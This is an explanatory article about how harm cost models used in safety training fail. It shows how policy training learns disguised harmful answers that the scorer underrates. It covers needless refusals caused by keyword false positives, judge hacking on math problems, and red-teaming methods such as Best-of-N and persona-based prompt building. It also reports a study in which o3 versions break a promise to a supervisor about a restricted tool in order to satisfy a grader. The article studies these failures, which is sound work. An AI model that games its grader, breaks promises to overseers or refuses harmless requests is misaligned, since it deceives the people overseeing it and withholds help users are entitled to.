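# Policy optimization and red-teaming as sources of error in harm cost models

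## What a harm cost model does and how its inputs can shift

A harm cost model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number for how harmful the response is. During training, the language model produces responses, the cost model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses rarer. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments, which would cost far too much to collect for every response, but the scores are sometimes wrong.

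Two activities expose the cost model's mistakes. Training moves the language model toward responses whose harm the cost model underrates. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a language model respond harmfully, exposes other mistakes. The two expose mistakes on different inputs, so fixing those found through one may not fix those found through the other. Researchers have measured most of the relevant effects on models that score general response quality, and far fewer on harm cost models, so much of what follows about cost models rests on analogy.

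### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Cost models grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the three usual stages of RLHF. Developers first train a language model to imitate example responses to instructions. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model R(x, y) to their choices, where x is the prompt and y is the response. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. The language model being trained is called the policy and is written π(y|x), the probability of each response y given the prompt x.

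The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. This is harmless when the aim is to increase the score, but it becomes a problem when the aim is to keep the score below a fixed limit.

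The last stage also includes a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the model close to the training distribution, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

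### Why some systems score harm separately

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A thorough, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. An annotator who must choose a single "better" response has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators weigh them differently.

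Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, modestly higher than the 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. The difference was larger in the researchers' own spot checks, where they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. A policy trained on the combined preferences became clearly more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness.

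Other developers have also split the signal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The system in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) has a safety scorer trained on adversarial prompts and harmful completions, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports a better balance between safety and refusals from split rewards than from a single preference reward. Splitting the signal requires an extra model. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), Safe RLHF involves training three models (reward, cost and policy), which takes a lot of memory and computation.

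A training method that uses two scores has to combine them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Both scores range from 0 to 1, so a response with a safety score of 0 gets zero reward however helpful it is. Safe RLHF uses a constraint instead of multiplying the scores.

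### The Safe RLHF formulation

Annotators in Dai and colleagues' project first labeled each response safe or harmful. It counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which run from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. Take a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, and let the label s be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The cost model C(x, y) learns by minimizing, on average over pairs,

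−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(x, y₂))

The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss, which pushes the score of the more harmful response above that of the less harmful one. The other two use the labels to push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues explain this by imagining a virtual response that sits on the boundary of safety and scores zero. Each label is then one more comparison, between the real response and the virtual one. These comparisons give the score a fixed threshold, which a plain reward model lacks.

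Both halves contribute. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the labels, a cost of zero would have no meaning and there would be no limit to enforce.

Ideally every response to every prompt would score at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and put an average in its place:

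maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ

Both averages are over prompts from the training pool and responses from the current policy. The limit τ was 0 in the first round of training and a stricter −3 in the two later rounds.

To solve this they used a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets the weight of cost. The policy trains on R − λC, divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 3 cost makes up three quarters of the total weight. (A KL penalty applies here as well.) The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier:

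ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average C − τ)

Here α is a step size, and the average is a moving average of recent cost model scores. λ grows when the average is over the limit, which gives harm more weight, and shrinks when the average is under it, which gives helpfulness more weight again. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness against harm as well as the changing λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from this formulation and lists successors, most of which replace the average with something stricter.

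A policy can meet a limit on average cost while still giving harmful responses, a problem Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". Suppose a policy gives two responses, with costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. One model they trained had an average cost below the limit, yet nearly half of its responses scored as unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of meeting even the average limit.

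### Two kinds of wrong score

All of this depends on the cost model, C, which can wrongly score a harmful response as safe (a false negative) or a harmless response as harmful (a false positive).

A false negative does damage in two ways. Because the policy trains on R − λC, the harmful response escapes the penalty, and a strongly negative score even works as a bonus. The score also lowers the average cost, which reduces λ and weakens the penalty on every other response. In the earlier pair with costs −10 and 5, if the −10 is a mistake, then both responses are harmful and the constraint still holds.

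False positives have the opposite effect. They teach the policy to avoid good answers, and they raise the average cost, which raises λ and makes the policy more cautious overall. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), which studies simulated environments rather than language models, notes that a learned cost with an upward bias can produce overly conservative policies.

Optimization affects underestimates and overestimates differently, though. Whenever λ is above zero, the policy is minimizing the *estimated* cost, and *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces a systematic underestimation of cost to this. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds that overestimates spread less, because the policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated cost. Both papers concern estimates of long-run cost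 in other kinds of reinforcement learning, but the same selection effect should occur with any learned score that a policy is trained to lower.

Published figures conflict on how often real cost models make each error. Dai and colleagues report that their cost models put responses on the correct side of zero 95.62% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. It caught all 534 harmful responses but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as harmful, for an accuracy of 57.8%. These results are hard to reconcile if they describe the same model, used with the same threshold on similar data. Pandit and colleagues were also proposing a replacement, so their figure needs some caution. The Safe RLHF cost model can also produce false negatives,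 although it produced none in that test. In a separate check on Pandit and colleagues' own prompts, it passed 94 responses as safe, and human experts judged 8 of those unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues offer two explanations for the false positives, one of which is that the cost model is sensitive to keywords. For example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, the response recommends calling a locksmith or waiting, and the cost model scores the response as unsafe. It also gives an unsafe score to a refusal that contains the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

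Their other explanation is that the pairwise term can outweigh the labels. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairs but only five labels. In their toy example, this imbalance raises a safe response's cost to about 0.1, just over the line into unsafe, when a still safer response has a cost of −0.9. But in Dai and colleagues' loss as written, each pair includes both of its labels, so the number of label terms grows with the number of pairs. Calculated that way, the first response's cost is −0.45, which is on the safe side. The pairwise term still reduces the margin, but the toy example doesn't show that it must push safe responses over the line, so the keyword examples are better evidence.

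### Who controls the prompt and who controls the response

During policy training, the algorithm draws a prompt x from a pool with probability p(x), and the policy writes a response y with probability π(y|x). The cost model therefore scores prompt-response pairs from the distribution p(x)π(y|x). It learned from pairs produced by an earlier prompt pool and an earlier policy, and either p(x) or π(y|x) can change after the cost model is trained.

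Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call the two changes prompt shift and response shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In a prompt shift, the prompts come from a different distribution than those in the scorer's training data. In one test, for example, they train a scorer on summaries of Reddit posts and apply it to summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same, but a different model, or an updated version of the same model, writes the responses.

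Policy training produces a response shift, which changes the distribution of responses to a given prompt, π(y|x), but not the distribution of prompts, p(x). *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a common problem in RLHF that results from this shift, where a reward model trained on earlier responses becomes inaccurate on those of the current policy. A red-teamer changes the prompts, and the policy still generates the responses. A scorer-targeted adversary is a model trained to write responses that a scorer misjudges, without using the policy.

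| Process | Who controls the prompt | Who controls the response | What it tries to maximize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy training | Nobody during the run; prompts come from a fixed pool | The policy, as training changes it | Reward minus λ times the *scored* cost |
| Red-teaming | The red-teamer | The policy, as it stands | Actual harm in the response, as a person or another model judges it |
| Scorer-targeted adversary | Nobody; prompts come from a fixed set | The adversary | The gap between the scorer's verdict and a better one |

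The last column matters as much as the middle two. Policy training uses only the score, not true harm. A red-teamer usually looks for responses that are truly harmful and may never look at the score. The adversary needs both the score and a measure of true harm, or at least a substitute for that measure. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used a second reward model as the substitute. Its adversary gets the highest reward when the target model rates a response above that prompt's usual level while the second model rates it very low. The paper attacked reward models for general quality. The equivalent for a cost model would be a harmful response that scores below zero.

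Red-teaming exposes the cost model to unfamiliar responses as well as unfamiliar prompts, because an unusual prompt leads even an unchanged policy to produce unusual responses. This could matter because LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that a reward model was more sensitive to shifts in responses than to shifts in prompts.

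Real projects also combine cases from different rows of the table. Dai and colleagues added successful red-team prompts to the training pool from the second round on, which changed the prompt distribution p(x) between rounds.

### A harmful response and a wrong score are different failures

A policy error is a harmful response, while a cost model error is a wrong score, and either can happen without the other. If the policy explains how to launder money and the cost model returns 5, the response is a policy error but the score is correct, and further training should make that response rarer. If the cost model would return −2 for a harmful text that the current policy never writes, the score is wrong but has no effect until the policy drifts toward writing such text. The locksmith answer involves a cost model error but no policy error.

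*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sorting in its red-teaming system, with a reward model as the scorer. It separates cases where the scorer favors a harmful text that the policy would not produce by itself, cases where the policy responds harmfully and the scorer catches it, and cases where both fail. When both fail, nothing inside the training loop corrects the policy. The type of failure determines whether the scorer gets new training data, the policy gets more training, or both. The sorting leaves out false positives because every case begins with an attempt to elicit harm.

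A successful attack therefore proves only a policy error. Whether the cost model is also wrong depends on the score it gives that response, which a red-teamer who records only the prompt and the harm has not checked.

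## Which errors policy optimization finds

Policy training tends to make a harmful response more common if the cost model underestimates its harm. How common it becomes depends on the reward model's score for the response, how much the cost model underestimates its harm, and how often the policy produced it before training. When training includes a KL penalty, one formula combines all three factors.

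### How training favors underrated harm

Take a single prompt x and write S(y) = R(x, y) − λC(x, y) for the combined score of a response y, where C is the *predicted* cost. Training with a KL penalty of strength β looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[S(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the policy at the start of training. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(S(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives S(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Put that into the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

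β ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same policy with calculus and calls it an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

Under the formula, if the cost model underestimates a response's harm by e points, the response's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of exp(λe/β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.25, an underestimate of 4 points multiplies the weight by almost 9 million.

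Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a harmful request, and λ = 1:

- A refusal has a starting probability of 0.60, a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, so its combined score is 2.
- An openly harmful answer has a starting probability of 0.39, a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, so it scores −1.
- A disguised harmful answer has a starting probability of only 0.01 and a reward of 2. Its true cost is 3, but the cost model predicts −1, so it scores 3.

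| Share of responses | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 93% | 89% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Openly harmful | 39% | 3% | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Disguised harmful | 1% | 4% | 11% | 48% | 99.7% |
| All harmful | 40% | 7% | 11% | 48% | 99.7% |

A weaker penalty allows more optimization. At first this makes the policy much safer, because open harm disappears faster than disguised harm grows. Total harm is lowest, at just under 7%, when β is about 0.84. Past that point, almost all the remaining harm is disguised, and more optimization only adds to it.

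The policy shifts toward the disguised answer as β falls because the penalty for moving away from the starting policy shrinks. A policy that always writes one response with starting probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p), which is about 0.5 for the refusal and 4.6 for the disguised answer. At β = 1 the penalty for always giving the disguised answer is 4.6 points, far more than its one-point lead in score. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.46 points, and the lead outweighs it. At β = 0.25 the two responses are nearly even after the penalty, so their shares are close to half and half.

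The mix of harm changes before the total does. At the start, 2.5% of harmful responses are disguised. At β = 1, total harm has fallen by more than 80%, but 58% of the remaining harm is disguised.

Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1 and split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost. At λ = 1, their objective has the same optimum as the formula above, apart from an extra term that keeps the policy close to its example data. The 99.7% figure is still not a forecast, because real scores have a different scale from the ones in this example, and real training stops after a limited number of steps, usually well short of the optimum.

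### Errors that training misses

Policy optimization exploits an error in the cost only if the response's reward is also high enough. Suppose the disguised answer is so garbled that its reward is 0 instead of 2. The cost model still underestimates its cost by 4 points, but its combined score is now 1, below the refusal's 2. At β = 0.1 its share falls to less than one in a million. Training therefore doesn't exploit cost errors on unhelpful responses, whereas an adversary trained only to fool the scorer isn't penalized for being unhelpful.

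Training can also reinforce a response only if the policy generates it, because the algorithm learns from samples, although the formula assigns a weight to every possible text. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained policies against automated safety judges by drawing 8 responses to each of 32 prompts at each of 300 steps, or 76,800 responses per run. A response that the policy generates once in a million samples would have about a 7% chance of appearing in such a run. Training can still reach rare responses in stages, if milder versions score well and reinforcing them makes the more extreme ones more likely.

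The KL penalty discourages rare responses, but it does little to discourage bad responses that the starting model already writes fairly often. According to *ARMOR* (2026), the usual form of the penalty penalizes the policy for writing text that is unlikely under the starting model, but not for abandoning good responses that the starting model gave. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the starting model already produced them.

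The prompt pool also limits which errors training can find. If no prompt in the pool leads the policy to a particular kind of misjudged response, training won't exploit or reveal the error. Developers sometimes narrow the pool further. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Qwen's developers, describes a training run that first removed every prompt whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, because the policy learns nothing from equal rewards. If the judge used for such filtering wrongly passes all eight responses, the filter removes the prompt, so training can't expose the judge's errors on it. The policy's behavior on removed prompts can still change, because the same parameters produce every response and a habit learned on one prompt can appear on another.

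### Why false positives stay hidden

Overestimates of harm have the opposite effect. Suppose a nurse asks which two common medicines are dangerous together. The policy initially answers 30% of the time and refuses 70%. The answer has a reward of 2 and a true cost of −2, but the cost model predicts a cost of 2 because of the word "dangerous". The refusal again has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2.

With λ = 1, β = 0.25 and a correct score, the policy would end up answering 99.9% of the time. With the wrong score, it answers about once in 7,000 tries. Because the false positive makes the misjudged answer so rare, a developer who samples the policy's responses and has people judge them afresh would need thousands of samples on this one prompt to see it. By contrast, the disguised harmful answer appears more often in the samples as the policy exploits the error more.

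The developer instead sees a refusal with a low cost, and that score is correct, so checking each response against its score will find no error. The developer has to ask whether the policy should have answered, which usually means testing it on harmless prompts and counting refusals. Even then, a needless refusal only suggests a false positive, because the reward may never have given the policy a reason to answer.

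### How the multiplier relaxes

So far λ has stayed at 1, but Safe RLHF adjusts it using a running average of the cost model's outputs. In the three-response example, the average predicted cost is −1 or lower in every column of the table after the start. At β = 0.1, it is −1 even though nearly every response is harmful and the true average cost is about 3. With a limit of zero, the constraint appears to be satisfied, so λ shrinks.

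If β stays at 0.25 and λ can vary, λ settles at about 0.29, where the predicted average is exactly zero. About 69% of responses are now disguised harm and 26% are open harm. Open harm returns even though the cost model scores it correctly, because each disguised answer contributes −1 to the average, which helps offset the open answers that contribute 3. If the cost model had scored the disguised answer correctly, the same limit would have held total harm to 40%. That is already lax, since refusals at −2 also offset harm, but the single scoring error more than doubles total harm.

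Dai and colleagues observed the multiplier falling in their first round of training once the policy met the limit, as they intended. The mechanism works as designed when the scores are right, but it cannot detect errors in them.

Some later methods remove part of the problem. Peng and colleagues, who named the "safety compensation" effect, replace C with max(C, 0) so that a very safe response can no longer offset a harmful one. They found that late in training, about a third of each batch was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few samples under their own method. In the example, this change would stop disguised answers from offsetting openly harmful ones. It would not make the disguised answers less attractive, because a predicted cost of −1 would become 0 and the policy would still receive no penalty for them.

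### Overoptimization of general reward models

The fall and rise of harm in the example mirrors a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured for general response quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the results.

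The true score first rose and then fell, while the score that the policy was trained on kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

true score = d·(a − b ln d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks its favorite. There the curve was

true score = d·(a − b·d)

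The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula peaks at a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it still held when they checked it on samples of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

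Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of error. Some errors are like random noise in the score, so selecting for a high score partly selects for lucky noise. The policy still improves, but less than its score suggests. They expect the later decline to come mostly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could move further before the decline, and more training data also helped.

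Changing the strength of the KL penalty affected how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the true score was the same regardless of strength. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In the tilting formula, too, a larger β limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the scorer's errors.

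*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data as a separate budget, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law.

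The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and treated a reward model's scores as the truth, though that model may share some of the smaller models' mistakes. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

### Policies that learn to satisfy a grader

More recent experiments don't always show an initial improvement. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school math problems without a KL penalty, using another language model as the judge. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. In one case, a policy with half a billion parameters trained against a judge with 3 billion. The judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers to new problems at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers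 fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose to almost 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. With the strongest judge, accuracy stayed at 33%.

Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One solution correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, added these up to 31 instead of 41, and passed. The judges had been prone to accept such answers before training, and training made the answers more common. This fits the sampling limit, since the policies amplified errors they were already making and did not discover strange new strings. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong at the start tended to be fooled less deeply. The experiments concern correctness and not harm, but a wrong solution that a judge accepts plays the same role as a harmful response that a cost model passes.

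The tilting formula doesn't require the policy to know that a scorer exists, but some models do seem to take their graders into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

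To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards a certain behavior and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The measure, called the grader gap, is

(rate of the behavior when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

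The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding-style choices, the gap in the grader's favor also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties changed much less.

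This could loosen two of the limits above. A policy that has a general idea of what its scorer will accept might exploit errors on prompts outside the training pool, and might try responses that it was never rewarded for. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. They changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences and found a growing motive to satisfy the grader, but they did not measure whether the model could find mistakes in a real scorer, such as a particular cost model.

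### Safety classifiers as rewards

Blanket refusal is the simplest way to satisfy a safety scorer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 if the Qwen3Guard classifier judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Without visible reasoning, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Two other models, used as independent judges, rated at least 99.7% of its responses safe.

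The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so a high refusal rate was partly appropriate. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of the benign prompts. The fault was in the reward, which gave no credit for helpfulness. The classifier may have made no mistakes, since a refusal is safe.

The Qwen team then added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and the two judges now disagreed. WildGuard, a safety classifier like Qwen3Guard, rated 98.1% of responses safe, while a much larger general-purpose model rated only 86.5% safe. Some of the difference comes from the larger model's stricter standards, since it also rated fewer of the untrained policy's responses safe than WildGuard did. The new reward may also have pushed the policy toward answers whose harm safety classifiers underestimate, but the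 experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a cruder reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to decide whether to answer questions about images. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favored refusing. As a 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose, a larger model acting as judge gave its responses lower ratings and classed 42.6% of them as reward hacking, or 48.1% when the training data included ambiguous cases. A 32-billion-parameter model showed less reward hacking, but more than half of its responses were still worse than before the training. With a reward that compared responses with reference answers, average quality improved at every model size. These rewards were hand-written rules, not learned cost models, so the experiment is better evidence about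 needless refusal than about false negatives.

Lee and colleagues ran the closest test of the mechanism in this section. Their main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Before any training, they checked Jev against human labels. Of 267 harmful responses, it passed 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. It never marked a benign response as harmful with that much confidence, so all its confident errors were of the kind that policy training can exploit.

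They then trained two policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the probability that a response was harmless as the reward on harmful prompts. A separate safety classifier, not used in the reward, tracked the remaining harm. In the main run, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. This rate fell in all 11 runs that used this reward, significantly in 7. But other harm usually fell faster, so the responses Jev confidently passed made up a growing share of the remaining harm. This matches the early part of the worked example, where total harm drops and the remainder becomes mostly disguised. None of these runs reached the later part, where underrated harm takes over.

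Confidently passed harm did rise when Lee and colleagues made a small change to the reward, rounding Jev's probability to pass or fail. It rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. With only two possible rewards, all eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same reward 92% of the time, so the policy learned nothing from those cases and got unusually large updates from the rest. The success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the change. However, the rise in confidently passed harm was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and measurements with a second reference model showed no significant change on those.

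In one run with WildGuard as the reward, the harm that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% by the second reference model's count. The first reference model labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Most of the additional harmful responses opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. This is the closest these experiments come to the disguised answer in the example, but the evidence comes from one run and one reference model, and no human checked it.

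Needless refusals also increased for the Qwen policy. On a benchmark that measures them, its refusal rate rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in another, even though its reward penalized refusals on benign prompts. The Llama policy refused slightly less than before. Confident false positives from Jev are an unlikely cause of the Qwen result, since Jev had made none in the earlier check. Refusing reliably scores well on harmful prompts, and the Qwen policy may have learned to refuse harmless ones as well.

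These counts depend on who judges the harm. When two people reviewed 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs, they confirmed only 13.3% of the suspected confident misses as harmful, and they often disagreed with each other. The automated reference models had overstated the level of such misses seven- to ninefold. Still, ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed were harmful in the final human labels, and two frontier language models from OpenAI and Anthropic each flagged at most one of them.

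## Which errors red-teamers find, and when they belong to the cost model

Red-teamers can write any prompt, so they reach responses that policy training never samples. A successful attack always shows an error in the policy, but it shows an error in the cost model only if that model would have scored the response at or below zero.

How often that is the case depends on the cost model's false negative rate on the harmful responses that attacks elicit. If the rate is 5%, 95 of every 100 successful attacks elicit responses that the cost model would penalize correctly, and the developer has mostly found new training prompts for the policy. If it is 50%, half of the attacks also expose cost model errors that need repair. The rates below were measured on safety judges, models that label a response safe or harmful, not on cost models like the one in Safe RLHF. They range from 2% to 100%, depending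 on the judge and how the response is written.

### How red-teamers choose prompts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large red-teaming effort at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 US crowdworkers to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in open-ended conversations. The workers chose their own topics. After each turn they saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation they rated their success from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

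A search like this covers only the attacks that people think to try. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by reusing a template. No attack tested the models' ability to write code, although the models had trained partly on Python programs. In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues found a class of role-play attacks that the released data doesn't contain. So a red-team report may list no successful attacks of some kind because nobody tried them.

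Automated attackers can try far more prompts, and each method has its own target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several. One adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing, though the rest of the reply may not be harmful. Another uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the replies. A third, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the characters of the prompt, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the response that a judge rates as most likely to be harmful.

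ARES, the red-teaming system of Liang and colleagues, builds its prompts from parts. A language model combines a harmful topic with a persona, a goal and a tactic, so that the request reads like ordinary professional work. Each part has a sampling weight, and after a successful attack the system multiplies the weights of the parts it used by

1 + 0.2·(harm score / 5) + 0.2·min(reward / 40, 1)

up to a cap. The harm score comes from a separate judge model and runs from 0 to 5. The reward comes from the reward model under attack. A prompt that gets a very harmful response and a very high reward raises its parts' weights by 40%, twice as much as one that gets the same harm score and a reward of zero. The search therefore drifts toward harm that the reward model rates highly. Most red-teaming has no such pull, because the score plays no part in it.

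### Sorting failures by which model failed

The same system sorts the errors it finds into three types. For every prompt, the attacking model also writes a harmful response and a safe one. The judge model then rates the policy's own response, and the reward model's scores show whether the attack caused a scoring error.

| Type | The policy's own response | The scorer's mistake | What needs repair |
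|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | It rates the prepared harmful response highly | The scorer |
| B | Harmful | None; it gives the response a low score | The policy |
| C | Harmful | It gives the response a high score | The scorer, then the policy |

Type C is a joint failure. A successful attack can be Type B or Type C but not Type A, because in Type A the policy behaved well. A red-teamer who saves only successful attacks would therefore discard Type A cases, which are evidence of scoring errors that later training might exploit. ARES keeps these cases only because it writes a harmful response in advance.

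Liang and colleagues turn Type A and Type C cases into preference pairs for retraining the reward model, and add the prompts from Type B and Type C cases to the policy's training pool. They repair the reward model first, because a policy trained against the old one would still be rewarded for the same harm.

Sorting attacks into these types would be easier with a cost model, because its scores have a fixed threshold. The ARES paper describes rewards as high or low without giving a cutoff. The types also don't fully cover the case where the policy responds harmfully and the scorer gives that response a low reward, but gives the prepared harmful response a high one. The attack looks like Type B, but the scorer has also made an error, on a text that the policy didn't write this time.

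Liang and colleagues give only a combined figure for all types of failure. When they attacked a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure of some type. Almost all of those failures could belong to the policy, or a large share could belong to the reward model. The threshold for harm was also low, since any harm score above 0 counted as unsafe and a score of 1 covers vague replies with no actionable guidance. Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of the safe ones and 96% of the unsafe ones. But they used the same policy rubric as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge followed the rubric, not that every reply scored above 0 is seriously harmful.

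### What human attackers found

In the Safe RLHF project, researchers attacked the policy by hand before the second and third rounds, because training had already dealt with most of the public safety prompts. Dai and colleagues sort the successful attacks into four types.

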